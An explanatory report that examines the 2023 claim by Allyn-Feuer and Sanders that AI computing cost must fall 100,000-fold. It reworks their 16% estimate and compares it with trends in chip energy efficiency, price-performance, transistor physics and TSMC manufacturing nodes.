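# The energy and manufacturing cost of computation as limits on AI, and the prospects of a 100,000-fold gain

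## What is the 100,000-fold claim, and how was it reached?

The cost of computing comes from manufacturing the equipment and from the electricity it uses. For most software, the cost of a calculation is too small to notice. Modern AI systems do so much arithmetic that the cost helps determine which jobs they can do for less than a person would charge.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) argued in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* that for AI to do nearly all human work at human prices, the computing cost of an hour's work would have to fall about 100,000-fold. They expected better chips to provide only a 10- to 100-fold reduction. Ari Allyn-Feuer directed AI products at the drug company GSK, and Ted Sanders was a research engineer at OpenAI who had written his doctoral thesis on possible successors to the silicon transistor. Their forecast has ten steps and also covers factors such as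 robots, regulation and wars, but they gave the lowest odds to the step about computing cost.

### The two costs of a calculation

A digital chip is a piece of silicon that can hold many billions of transistors. A transistor is an electrical switch with no moving parts. The voltage on one terminal, the gate, controls whether current flows between two other terminals. A handful of transistors can compare two binary digits, and thousands can multiply two numbers.

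Engineers measure AI computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a machine does each second. Neural networks, the programs behind nearly all current AI, consist mostly of such operations in huge parallel batches, and an AI accelerator is a chip specialized for that work. The standard of comparison in this debate is Nvidia's H100, a 2022 accelerator with about 80 billion transistors that sold for roughly $30,000 to $40,000 in 2023.

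Developers pay for computation at two stages. Training is the long calculation that sets a model's internal numbers so that it can do useful work. Inference is running the finished model. A company can spread the cost of training over all the model's later use, but it pays for inference every hour the model runs.

A joule is a unit of energy, and a watt is a rate of one joule per second. Utilities charge by the kilowatt-hour, which is the energy a 1,000-watt device uses in an hour, or 3.6 million joules. Dividing a chip's FLOP/s by its watts gives FLOP per joule, the standard measure of its energy efficiency.

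An H100 costs much more to buy than to power. Spread over five years of continuous use, its $35,000 price comes to about 80 cents an hour, while Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put its electricity at about 10 cents an hour. Together, these roughly account for the floor of $1 an hour that they set for the chip and its power alone. Rents are higher because they also cover the rest of the server, the network, the building, the staff and the owner's profit.

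Servers also cost far more than electricity across whole data centers. They make up 60% of the total cost of ownership in a typical one-gigawatt AI data center, according to *The finances of AI*, a data collection from the research group Epoch AI. Its cost model is based on a newer Nvidia system than the H100 and gives a total cost of $8.5 million per megawatt per year. At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, a megawatt of continuous load uses about $0.6 million of electricity a year, or about 7% of that total, excluding cooling.

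Electricity costs less than hardware today, but it matters to the long-run argument because the two costs fall for different reasons. Making chips more cheaply lowers the hardware cost of an operation but not its electricity cost.

### From a human brain to a million dollars an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders wrote for a contest run by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organization since renamed Coefficient Giving. In March 2023, it asked for arguments that might change its views on when transformative AI would arrive and how dangerous it could be. Schukraft's *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* reports 135 submissions. *AI Worldviews Contest Winners*, a record of the prizes from Open Philanthropy's partner foundation Good Ventures, lists six winning entries, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's is not among them.

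The contest rules defined artificial general intelligence, or AGI, as something like AI that people can quickly and affordably train to do nearly all economically and strategically valuable tasks "at roughly human cost or less". Allyn-Feuer and Sanders called this "transformative AGI" to distinguish it from AI that is as intelligent as a person but too expensive to use widely. They took "roughly human cost" to mean $25 an hour, a generous limit because 90% of the world's workers earn less. The $25 has to cover inference, a share of the training cost and, where the job needs one, a robot body.

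The sum itself is short:

1. One AI doing one person's work in real time needs 10^20 to 10^21 FLOP/s. This is their estimate of what the human brain does, near the top of the published range, and they reached it by treating each neuron as a small neural network in itself.
2. An H100 delivers about 10^15 useful FLOP/s. Its best-case rating is four times higher, but that assumes 8-bit numbers, a trick for skipping zeros, and no idle time.
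3. The AI therefore needs between 100,000 and 1 million H100s.
4. At $2.50 an hour for each chip, it costs $250,000 to $2.5 million an hour to run.

Elsewhere they round this to $1 million an hour.

The price in the last step was an assumption about what very large buyers would pay. The cheapest cloud rate found in May 2023 was $4.76 an hour. The assumed price has held up rather well. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports $2.74 for mid-October 2026, from an index of actual deals, and a median advertised rate of $3.53. Rents reflect scarcity as well as cost, and they rose in 2026. *The Great GPU Shortage*, by the chip-industry research firm SemiAnalysis, describes surge pricing in the rental market. At $2.74, the same AI would cost $274,000 to $2.74 million an hour. The 2023 calculation was therefore not based on an inflated rent, though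 this comparison does not measure progress, since a buyer in 2026 could choose newer chips that do more per dollar.

The choice of machine matters more. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders did the same calculation for the CS-2, a Cerebras computer built around a single chip the size of a silicon wafer, which leased for about $1.6 million a year. They got $3 million to $30 million an hour. They then chose the H100 instead because it was more favorable to AI.

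### Why five orders of magnitude

Dividing $250,000 and $2.5 million by the $25 target gives a shortfall of 10,000-fold to 100,000-fold, or four to five orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Allyn-Feuer and Sanders nevertheless ask for at least five, and in one place for "five or six".

They chose five orders of magnitude rather than four because inference can't use up the whole $25 an hour. With a four-order gain, the cheaper version of the AI would cost $25 an hour to run, leaving nothing for other expenses. With a five-order gain, inference would cost $2.50 to $25 an hour. They sketch a budget of about $8 each for inference, training and the robot. Inference would fit this budget if its cost fell in the lower part of that range.

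The gain needs to be this large because of training. They estimated that training a human-level model would take 10^30 to 10^35 operations, which would have cost $700 billion to $70 quadrillion at 2023 prices. A 100,000-fold gain would cut that to between $7 million and $700 billion. Even $700 billion would add only about $10 to the cost of an hour of work if a single trained model did tens of billions of hours. They thought this plausible because a medium-sized profession already involves hundreds of millions of working hours a year, and developers could train one general model and branch it into specialists.

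The calculation is easier to test if it starts from what the money buys. In 2023, ten H100s could be rented for an hour for $25, and together they provided about 10^16 useful FLOP/s. If a person's work takes no more computation than that, inference already meets the target without better hardware, and a further gain of about threefold would bring it within the $8 budget. If the work takes 10^21 FLOP/s, inference alone needs a 100,000-fold gain. The required gain therefore depends directly on how much computation the work needs.

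### The electricity sum

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought energy was a harder problem than manufacturing, and they calculated it separately. An H100 chip draws 700 watts at full load, but the rest of the data center uses power too. Epoch AI counts an AI data center's power in nested layers: the accelerators, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility with its cooling and losses. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders used round factors to cover these layers. They doubled the 700 watts for the other electronics, doubled the result for cooling, and then halved it on the assumption that chips run on average at half their maximum power. That gives 1.4 kilowatts per chip.

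At seven cents per kilowatt-hour, running one H100 at 1.4 kilowatts costs about 10 cents an hour. A million H100s, the number needed for one AI worker at the top of the range, would use about $100,000 of electricity an hour and draw 1.4 gigawatts, more than the data center in Epoch AI's model.

The rental price already includes power, so this $100,000 is part of the $2.5 million, or 4% of it. Electricity's share would grow as chips got cheaper. If manufacturers cut every other cost a hundredfold and energy efficiency stayed the same, the $2.40 an hour for hardware and overhead would fall to 2.4 cents, but the electricity would still cost 10 cents. The total would fall only about 20-fold, and electricity would make up about 80% of what remained.

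They draw a harsher comparison from the electricity calculation than from the dollar calculation, partly because they use a different hourly benchmark. They compare the $100,000 with $10 an hour, to undercut well-paid office workers, and with $1 an hour, to undercut the world's median worker. The gaps are four and five orders of magnitude, to which they add more for the other things an hour's wage has to buy. Against the $25 an hour they use everywhere else, the gap is 4,000-fold, or 400-fold at the lower brain estimate, which they leave out of the electricity calculation. If a third of the $25 is reserved for power, the required energy gain is three to four orders of magnitude. That is less than five or six, but still far beyond what they think transistors can deliver by 2043.

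### Where they thought the gain would come from

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders looked at four ways of closing the energy gap.

- Cheaper electricity. Only a rapid breakthrough in nuclear fusion could cut the price by orders of magnitude, and the waste heat from a large population of such AIs would then be a problem in itself. They put the odds of getting there this way below 1%.
- Less energy for each switching of a transistor. They put the odds of a five-order gain well below 1%, on the ground that conventional transistors are already up against a limit set by thermodynamics.
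- Fewer transistors for each operation, through better circuit design. The pace of recent Nvidia chips, about 50% every three years, would give a factor of about 7 in fifteen years. They allowed that a great acceleration might make it 100.
- Fewer operations for each hour of human-level work. This they called an entirely open question.

The odds on the first two are for a single route supplying the whole gain, which isn't necessary because gains along different routes multiply. Electricity at half the price, transistors that use a fifth of the energy and designs that need a seventh of the switches would together give a factor of 70, and none of these improvements would be extraordinary. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders settled on an overall hardware forecast of about that size, a 10- to 100-fold reduction in the total cost of an operation.

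They never expected transistors to supply the full 100,000-fold gain, although some people quote the figure as a demand on chipmakers. They thought the most plausible path combined one to two orders of magnitude from cheaper computation with three to four from AI that needs less computation than a brain. A 100-fold gain in hardware and a 1,000-fold cut in the computation needed would reach 100,000, as would 10-fold and 10,000-fold. They wrote that if AI at human cost exists by 2043, they are more than 99% sure the reason will be its low need for computation.

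### How they reached 16%

To get a probability, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders crossed two sets of guesses.

One is about hardware. Taking the H100 of 2023 as the base, they gave a 2% chance to no gain in computation per dollar by 2043, 50% to a gain of about 10 times, 40% to 100 times, 6% to 1,000 times and 2% to 10,000 times or more. The middle of this distribution is in line with past progress. They found that FLOP/s per dollar rose 2.1-fold in about three years between the A100, Nvidia's previous accelerator, and the H100, or about 27% a year. Fifteen more years at that rate would give a gain of about 38-fold. They counted only fifteen years because they reserved the last five before 2043 for building up production.

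The other set concerns how much computation a human-equivalent AI needs. They listed ten levels, from 10^16 FLOP/s or less up to 10^25 or more, and gave each a 10% chance. Such an even spread over nine orders of magnitude implies that they have very little idea, and they write, "We really don't know the answer to this question."

In 2023, $1 an hour bought 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP/s. The hourly cost of an AI in dollars is therefore the FLOP/s it needs, divided by 4 × 10^14 and by the hardware gain since then. Each combination of need and gain has a probability, and adding up the probabilities of the combinations that cost less than $25 an hour reproduces the paper's answer.

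| Computing need (FLOP/s) | Chance of this need | Hardware gain that brings the cost under $25 | Chance of that gain | Joint chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^16 or less | 10% | 10 times or more | 98% | 9.8% |
| 10^17 | 10% | 100 times or more | 48% | 4.8% |
| 10^18 | 10% | 1,000 times or more | 8% | 0.8% |
| 10^19 | 10% | 10,000 times or more | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10^20 and above (six levels) | 60% | beyond the grid | 0% | 0% |
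| Total | | | | 15.6% |

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders report 15.6% as 16%. The figure depends heavily on how they treat pairings that cost exactly $25 an hour, which is the limit. A need of 10^17 with a tenfold gain costs this much, as does a need of 10^18 with a hundredfold gain. Their cost table rounds these up to $30, and their total leaves them out. Four such pairings include a hardware gain, and counting them would add 9.8 points, raising the answer to about 25%. Leaving them out is defensible, since an AI that spends $25 an hour on inference has no money left for training or a robot. But by the same reasoning, some of the pairings just under the limit are doubtful too, and with steps as coarse as a factor of ten, the method cannot place the answer much more precisely than between a tenth and a quarter.

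The result also depends more on the guess about AI's needs than on the guess about hardware. If hardware were certain to improve 100,000-fold, the chance of success would rise to only 50%, because the other half of the distribution has AI needing 10^21 FLOP/s or more. If the hardware odds stayed the same but AI were known to need 10^16 FLOP/s, the chance would be 98%. Lowering all ten levels of need by a factor of ten, which is well within the disagreement about the brain, would raise the chance from 16% to about 26%. Of the original 15.6 percentage points, 13 come from cases in which hardware improves only 10-fold or 100-fold, about what its recent pace would give.

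This is a problem for the forecast, because the amount of computation AI needs is its most uncertain estimate. The text is also inconsistent about the low end of the range, which matters most. It gives the probability that AI needs a thousandth of a brain's computation or less as 20% in one passage and about 30% in another.

The 16% is then multiplied by nine other probabilities, including 60% for inventing the algorithms, 40% for finding a way to train AI faster than people learn, and 46% for building enough chip factories and power plants. The product is 0.4%. Replacing the 16% with 100% would raise it to 2.5%, so someone who rejects the whole argument about computing cost could still accept the conclusion that the chance by 2043 is very low. The cost argument can also be sound even if multiplying ten such numbers is a poor way to forecast.

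### Can hardware do it, must it, and by when?

The 100,000-fold figure runs together three questions that call for different evidence.

Whether hardware can improve that much depends on how little energy a switch can use, what a finished chip costs to make, and how much of the chip does useful arithmetic. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated an 8% chance that transistors would achieve even a thousandfold gain in cost by 2043, and a less than 1% chance that some new device would replace them at scale in time. Both estimates can be checked against the record of chips since 2023 and known physical limits, without settling how AI works.

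Whether hardware must improve that much depends on how much computation a job takes. The evidence comes from how much computation AI systems use, and what they cost, when they do work that people would otherwise be paid for. In 2023 the brain was about the only system doing the full range of human work, so it was natural to start by reasoning from it. The answer also depends on how the AI is defined. "Nearly all" valuable tasks includes plumbing and nursing, so an AI that did every office job for a dollar an hour would not qualify, even though it would change the economy a great deal. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders were open about this. They expected "stunning advancements" within twenty years, but thought AI that was both cheap and able to do almost everything was unlikely by 2043.

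The argument depends more on the date than on the physics. For 2100, they raised the odds of computing cost falling far enough to 75%, from 16%, and the overall odds of transformative AGI to 41%, from 0.4%. They thought the extra decades would make gains of two, three or four orders of magnitude in transistors more likely, and would make a non-silicon computer a substantial possibility.

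## How fast are energy efficiency and price-performance improving?

Computing hardware has improved exponentially for decades, both in operations per joule and in the speed a dollar buys. The yearly rate has varied, though, and a few percentage points greatly change how long a 100,000-fold gain would take.

### Computations per joule since the 1940s

The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey found that from the 1940s to about 2010, the number of computations per joule doubled about every 1.57 years for machines running at full speed, a trend now called Koomey's law. In *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis*, a summary of his results, Koomey noted that efficiency improved faster in the era of vacuum tubes than when each transistor was still a separate part. *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026) puts the energy of one operation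 at about 100 joules in the 1940s and on the order of picojoules (trillionths of a joule) in modern accelerators.

Koomey later revised the law. In 2016 he and Samuel Naffziger, an engineer at the chipmaker AMD, wrote in Electronic Design that since about 2000 each doubling had taken around 2.6 years. The old pace gives a gain of about 80-fold in a decade, and the new one about 14-fold. *Sustainable Computing* (2022) attributes the slowdown partly to the failure around 2005 of Dennard scaling, the rule that smaller transistors run at lower voltages.

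Supercomputers have improved at the slower pace. *Analysis of the carbon footprint of HPC* (2025) reports that the best machine on the Green500, a ranking by energy efficiency, went from 4.5 billion FLOP/J in late 2013 to 65 billion in 2023. That is a doubling about every two and a half years.

### AI chips per joule

AI accelerators may have improved a little faster. *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (Rahman, 2024) estimated that the FLOP/J of leading chips doubles every two years. The latest figure, in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), is still roughly 40% a year, but the same sentence gives a doubling time of 2.7 years, which is equivalent to 29% a year. Epoch AI's own example is closer to the lower rate, since Nvidia's B200 of 2024 does about three times as much computation per watt as the A100 of 2020, an improvement of 32% a year.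 For whole AI supercomputers, *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) found 34% a year, almost all of it from better chips. About a third a year is probably a safer estimate of recent improvement than 40%.

*How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) gives a much higher estimate of growth in speed per watt, 55% a year, based on Nvidia's fastest data-center chip of each year from 2007 to 2025. It uses 16-bit speed throughout, because a chip does roughly twice as many operations per second when the numbers are half as long, and a comparison that switched to shorter numbers would count this as progress in the hardware. But the 55% still includes a large one-time gain. Nvidia added 16-bit circuits in 2016 and Tensor Cores, which multiply small grids of numbers in one step, in 2017, and together these raised 16-bit speed about tenfold. Without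 that jump, growth over the eighteen years would average about 37% a year.

### What a dollar buys

The best-known figure for price-performance is a 49% yearly gain since 2023. Epoch AI calculates it from estimated sales of 24 accelerators:

1. It gives each chip a score, which is its peak operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operand. A chip doing 16-bit operations therefore scores the same as one doing twice as many 8-bit operations.
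2. For each quarter, it adds up the scores of all the chips sold and divides by what buyers spent on them, in 2025 dollars. Popular chips therefore count for more.
3. It fits an exponential curve to the twelve quarters from early 2023 to the end of 2025.

The 90% interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year, because almost all the growth came in one burst. Until mid-2024 the average improved by only 6% a year, because most buyers were still choosing the H100 or the closely related H200. These chips took about 70% of spending in the second quarter of 2024, and Epoch AI's price for them had fallen only from $30,000 to $28,000. Another tenth went to the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market that offered about a third as much performance per dollar. Buyers then moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation, whose GB200 and GB300 deliver about 1.8 and 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as an H100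 and accounted for nearly 80% of spending by the end of 2025.

One change of chip generation is weak evidence for a long-run rate. From the first quarter to the last, the average rose 2.5-fold in two and three-quarter years, or 40% a year. The fitted curve is steeper because the growth came late in the period. Number formats also inflate the figure somewhat. The GB300 has extra circuits for 4-bit arithmetic, which make its score 50% higher than it would be at 8-bit speed. If the GB300 is scored on 8-bit speed instead and the rest of Epoch AI's data is unchanged, the overall gain falls to about 2.1-fold, or 30% a year.

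Older and simpler comparisons give similar or lower rates. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cited an earlier Epoch AI estimate of 26% a year for 2006 to 2021, but thought 20% was more realistic if a burst of progress before 2008 was excluded. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the A100 at $10,000 to $15,000 and the B200 at $30,000 to $40,000. At the midpoints of those ranges, 16-bit speed per dollar rose about 2.6-fold in four years, or 27% a year.

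All these figures use peak specifications, which assume that the arithmetic units never wait for data. Real speed also depends on memory, networks and software. Over the long run, peak figures have overstated progress, since Del Sozzo and colleagues found that the top chips' arithmetic speed grew 69% a year while the rate at which memory could supply them with data grew only 30%. For inference, peak figures may understate recent progress. *The 1/W Law* (2026) projects that a B200 will produce 2.8 times as many tokens (words or pieces of words) per watt as an H100 at 16 bits, though its peak arithmetic per watt is only about 1.5 times as high. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold. The price figures are also distorted, because they include Nvidia's large margin but value Google's and Amazon's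 chips at close to what those companies pay their suppliers.

### From the V100 to Rubin

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders based their view of hardware progress on three generations of eight-accelerator Nvidia servers. The prices are in 2023 dollars.

| | V100 server (2017) | A100 server (2020) | H100 server (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $183,000 | $226,000 | $349,000 |
| Maximum power | 3.5 kW | 6.5 kW | 11 kW |
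| Transistors in the accelerators | 169 billion | 432 billion | 640 billion |
| Speed as they listed it (FLOP/s) | 1 × 10^15 | 5 × 10^15 | 16 × 10^15 |

From this they concluded that progress was slowing. By their count, speed per dollar rose 4.1-fold from the V100 to the A100 but only 2.1-fold from the A100 to the H100, and speed per watt rose 2.7-fold and then 1.8-fold. However, their speeds for the two newer servers assume that the chips skip zeros, which doubles the rating and which the V100 cannot do. Without it, speed per dollar doubled both times, and speed per watt rose about 1.3-fold and then 1.8-fold. So the table shows no slowdown in speed per dollar or per watt. It does show one in manufacturing, where transistors per dollar doubled in the first step and did not improve in the second.

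They split the 3.2-fold increase in speed from the A100 to the H100 into three factors. Transistor density rose by about 50%, clock speed (the number of cycles a chip runs each second) by about 40%, and operations per transistor per cycle by about 50%. They expected growth in the first two to slow and were unsure about the third.

Three more generations have appeared since. The next table compares single chips, without zero-skipping and with the number format held constant. The H100 and Blackwell figures come from Nvidia's comparison of the two, with 16-bit speed taken as half of 8-bit speed. Rubin's speeds come from Nvidia's specifications for the Rubin system, and its power and transistor count come from *Vera Rubin* (Chu, Patel and Nishball, 2026).

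| Chip | Transistors (billions) | 16-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | 8-bit speed (10^15 FLOP/s) | Maximum power (W) | 16-bit efficiency (10^12 FLOP/J) | 8-bit efficiency (10^12 FLOP/J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (2020) | 54 | 0.31 | – | 400 | 0.8 | – |
| H100 (2022) | 80 | 1 | 2 | 700 | 1.4 | 2.9 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 208 | 2.5 | 5 | 1,200 | 2.1 | 4.2 |
| Blackwell Ultra (2025) | 208 | 2.5 | 5 | 1,400 | 1.8 | 3.6 |
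| Rubin (2026) | 336 | 4 | 17.5 | 1,800–2,300 | 1.7–2.2 | 7.6–9.7 |

Blackwell is 2.5 times as fast as the H100, mainly because it has 2.6 times as many transistors, on two large pieces of silicon instead of one. It also draws 1.7 times the power, so efficiency rose only about 1.5-fold. Blackwell Ultra is faster than Blackwell at 4-bit calculations but not at 8-bit or 16-bit ones, and its maximum power is higher.

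Rubin's efficiency gains depend heavily on the number format. Nvidia doubled the width of the Tensor Cores for 4-bit and 8-bit numbers but left the 16-bit part unchanged. From the H100 to Rubin, efficiency improved by 5–12% a year at 16 bits and 28–36% a year at 8 bits. The upper ends of these ranges are a little high because they combine Rubin's full speed with its lower power setting. At 16 bits, operations per joule have improved little or not at all since 2024.

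The equipment around the chips has also improved. An H100 server at maximum power delivers about 0.7 × 10^12 FLOP/J at 16 bits, before cooling. Nvidia's design for a 100-megawatt Rubin site would deliver 1.6 × 10^12 FLOP/J, counting everything on the site. That is about 2.3 times as much, a larger gain than the chips alone would give, although it compares a server's rated maximum with a manufacturer's plan for a whole site.

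### How long would a 100,000-fold gain take?

At a constant yearly growth rate *g*, the number of years needed is ln(100,000) / ln(1 + *g*).

| Trend | Yearly gain | Years to 100,000-fold | Date, starting from 2023 | Gain in 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price-performance since 2023 | 49% | 29 | 2052 | 400-fold |
| Energy efficiency of AI chips, Epoch AI's headline rate | 40% | 34 | 2057 | 160-fold |
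| Koomey's law after 2000 (doubling every 2.6 years) | 31% | 43 | 2066 | 55-fold |
| Price-performance, 2006 to 2021 | 26% | 50 | 2073 | 32-fold |

Epoch AI's interval for the improvement in price-performance is 36% to 66% a year, so a 100,000-fold gain in price-performance alone would take 23 to 37 years. Gains in energy efficiency and price-performance can't be multiplied together to get a shorter estimate, because electricity and hardware are separate costs.

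A 100,000-fold gain would require the trend to continue for nearly seventeen doublings. The computing power of an H100 would then cost about 30 cents and run on 7 thousandths of a watt. Some of the past gains came from changes that can't be repeated, such as Nvidia's introduction of Tensor Cores. Developers have also gone from 32-bit numbers to 8 or 4 bits, and Epoch AI thinks they have already taken most of the easy gains from this. Going from 4 bits to a single bit would allow only two more halvings. Bigger chips with more power are faster, but they don't use less energy per operation as a result. To keep the average rate from dropping, new sources of improvement would have to replace these as they ran out.

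Koomey's law shows the risk of assuming that a long-running trend will continue. It had held for more than fifty years by 2000, and a forecaster who extended it then would have expected energy efficiency to improve nearly 100,000-fold by 2026. At the slower pace that Koomey and Naffziger found, the gain over those 26 years is about 1,000-fold.

### The 2023 forecast so far

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders forecast a 10- to 100-fold gain over fifteen years, which is 17% to 36% a year, and the pace they extrapolated was 27%. At that pace, hardware would have improved 1.9-fold from early 2023 to the end of 2025. In Epoch AI's data it improved 2.5-fold, or about 2.1-fold if the GB300 is scored on its 8-bit speed. Hardware has therefore improved somewhat faster than they expected, and how much faster depends mostly on whether 4-bit arithmetic counts. If the 49% rate lasted fifteen years, the gain would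 be four times the top of their range. At 30% a year, it would be about 50-fold, which is within the range.

Their expectations for the three factors were partly right. Clock speed growth did slow, with Rubin's clock only about 20% faster than the H100's after four years. Density increased more than they predicted. The H100 has 80 billion transistors on one large piece of silicon, Blackwell has 104 billion on each of its two, and Rubin has up to 168 billion on each. From the H100 to Rubin, operations per transistor per cycle rose by about 70% at 8 bits, which matches their extrapolation of 50% every three years, but fell by about a fifth at 16 bits.

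## Why did smaller transistors make computing cheaper, and why is the effect fading?

For about fifty years, computing got cheaper mainly because chipmakers kept making transistors smaller. Smaller transistors lowered both the hardware cost and the electricity cost of a calculation, for separate reasons. The energy benefit weakened around 2005, and the manufacturing benefit has weakened since.

### Two benefits of shrinking

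Factories make chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon usually 300 millimeters across. Processing a wafer costs about the same however many transistors its pattern contains. Halving the area of each transistor therefore doubles the number on a wafer and halves the cost of each, as long as the finer pattern doesn't make the wafer more expensive to process.

Smaller transistors use less energy because they move less charge. A transistor's gate and the wires attached to it store charge, and their capacitance, C, is the amount they store per volt. Each time a circuit charges and discharges them, it draws CV² of energy from the power supply, where V is the voltage. Smaller transistors have smaller gates and shorter wires, which lowers C. Lowering the voltage saves even more because V is squared, so halving it cuts the energy to a quarter.

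### Dennard scaling and its failure

In 1974, the IBM engineer Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers divide every dimension of a transistor, and its voltage, by the same factor *s*:

- Capacitance falls by *s*. The gate's area falls by *s*², but its insulating layer is thinner, which raises the capacitance of each unit of area by *s*.
- The energy of each switch, CV², falls by *s*³.
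- The transistor can switch *s* times as often, so its power falls by *s*².
- The same area holds *s*² times as many transistors, so power per unit of area stays constant.

In a typical generation, *s* was about 1.4. The new chip had twice as many transistors, ran 40% faster and used about a third of the energy per switch, without producing more heat per square millimeter.

Around 2005, voltage stopped falling in proportion to transistor size. At a constant voltage, the same shrink cuts the energy per switch by a factor of only 1.4, instead of 2.7. Twice as many transistors then produce 1.4 times as much heat per square millimeter at the old clock speed, and twice as much if the clock also speeds up by 40%. Chipmakers mostly gave up on faster clocks and used the extra transistors to do more operations in parallel, which suits neural networks well. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that clock speeds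 have topped out at 1 to 5 billion cycles a second since the mid-2000s.

### Why voltage stopped falling

A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. Its gate controls an energy barrier that electrons must cross to pass through. Heat gives the electrons a spread of energies, and the share with enough energy to cross a barrier of height E is proportional to e^(−E/kT), where T is the temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy.

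Changing the gate voltage by V changes the barrier by at most qV, where q is the charge of an electron. The current therefore changes by at most a factor of e^(qV/kT). Setting that factor to ten gives the smallest voltage that can change the current tenfold:

V = (kT/q) × ln 10

At room temperature (300 kelvin), kT/q is 25.9 millivolts and ln 10 is 2.303, which gives 59.5 millivolts. Engineers call this the limit of 60 millivolts per decade, where a decade is a factor of ten. Real transistors need somewhat more because part of the gate's voltage doesn't reach the barrier. A better material or shape can bring a conventional transistor closer to the limit but not below it, because temperature is the only property of the device in the formula.

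The limit matters because a chip has billions of transistors, and all of them leak current, including the majority that are idle at any moment. Suppose leakage accounts for 5% of a chip's power. If engineers lowered the voltage at which its transistors turn on by 60 millivolts, leakage would rise tenfold, to 50% of the chip's original power.

For a transistor to carry 100,000 times as much current when it is on as when it is off, its voltage must swing by at least five times 60 millivolts, or 0.3 volts. Chips now run at roughly 0.7 volts. Lowering that to 0.3 volts would reduce the energy per switch by a factor of (0.7/0.3)², or about 5.4. That estimate is optimistic, because transistors switch slowly at such a low voltage, and a chip would need more of them to do the same work per second.

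Allyn-Feuer and Sanders thought this limit would rule out a large saving in energy per switch. It constrains only the voltage, but capacitance can't supply the rest of a 100,000-fold gain either. After a 5.4-fold saving from voltage, capacitance would have to fall by a factor of about 18,000, and it falls roughly in proportion to length. In the N2 process of TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most leading AI chips, a transistor takes up a square about 55 nanometers (billionths of a meter) wide. A transistor 18,000 times narrower would be far smaller than an atom.

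Cooling would save less energy than the formula implies. At 77 kelvin, the temperature of liquid nitrogen, the limit falls to about 15 millivolts, so the energy of a switch could in principle fall 15-fold. But even an ideal refrigerator uses 2.9 joules to remove each joule of heat at that temperature, so total energy use would fall only about fourfold. Some experimental switches avoid the limit because they don't rely on heat to carry electrons over a barrier.

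### Density and power, node by node

Chipmakers sell their manufacturing processes as nodes, such as TSMC's N5 and N3E. The number in a node's name once described a length on the chip but is now only a label. The following figures come from TSMC, from an updated comparison in AnandTech's *TSMC Unveils N2 Process Node*, and, for N5's density, from Allyn-Feuer and Sanders. "Logic" means the circuits that calculate, not those that store data.

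| Node and start of production | Compared with | Logic density | Whole-chip density | Power at the same speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| N7 (2018) | N16 | 3× | – | −55% |
| N5 (2020) | N7 | 1.88× | – | −30% |
| N3E (2023) | N5 | 1.6× | 1.3× | −34% |
| N2 (2025) | N3E | up to 1.2× | 1.15× | −25% to −30% |
| N2P (a refined N2) | N3E | 1.2× | 1.15× | −36% |
| A14 (planned for 2028) | N2 | over 1.2× | about 1.2× | −25% to −30% |

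Allyn-Feuer and Sanders described a steeper decline, with density rising 88% at N5, 30% at N3E and a forecast 10% at N2. The first figure is for logic alone, while the other two are for a mixed chip, which AnandTech describes as 50% logic, 30% memory and 20% analog circuits. For logic alone, the gains are 88%, 60% and 20%. N2's mixed-chip gain was 15%, slightly above the forecast, according to Tom's Hardware. Progress has still slowed a lot, but TSMC expects A14 to be about as large a step as N2, so the gains are no longer shrinking with each node.

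Multiplying the logic gains from N5 to A14 gives a 2.3-fold increase in density over eight years, or 11% a year. *TSMC's A14 1.4nm-class node is ready for chip design* (Shilov, 2026) reports a 23% cut in power from N2P to A14. Combined with the two earlier steps, this makes an A14 transistor about three times as efficient as an N5 transistor at the same speed, a gain of 15% a year. On a logarithmic scale, that is about half the rate at which the efficiency of AI chips as a whole improves, so the other half has to come from design and shorter number formats. At 15% a year, transistors would become eight times as efficient in fifteen years.

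These figures come from the manufacturer and don't entirely agree with each other. *IEDM 2025* (Jones, 2025) compares TSMC's announced power savings with a graph in a draft of the company's technical paper on N2. Together, the announced savings amount to a less than ninefold improvement since the 28-nanometer node of 2011, or at most about 17% a year. The graph shows larger gains from N7 onward, including 55% for N2, where TSMC had announced 30%. TSMC left the graph out of the final paper, and Jones could not explain why it differed from the announcements.

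Other manufacturers aren't shrinking transistors any faster. Samsung announced a 25% power saving for its 2-nanometer process, according to Jones of the chip-analysis firm TechInsights. Jones estimates that TSMC's 2-nanometer process has the densest logic, followed by Intel's 18A and then Samsung's, and that Intel's is the fastest of the three.

### What happened to the cost of a transistor

Packing transistors more densely lowers the cost of each one only if density rises faster than the price of a wafer, and for some time it has barely done so. In *The Transistor Cliff*, Constantin uses estimates from the consulting firm International Business Strategies to argue that the cost of a transistor stopped falling in 2011 and has risen since. Nvidia's server prices suggest a later date. In the earlier comparison of the V100, A100 and H100, transistors per dollar doubled between 2017 and 2020,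 then stopped improving. Those prices include Nvidia's profit and the rest of the server, so they are a poor measure of manufacturing cost, but both sources indicate that transistors were no longer getting cheaper by the early 2020s.

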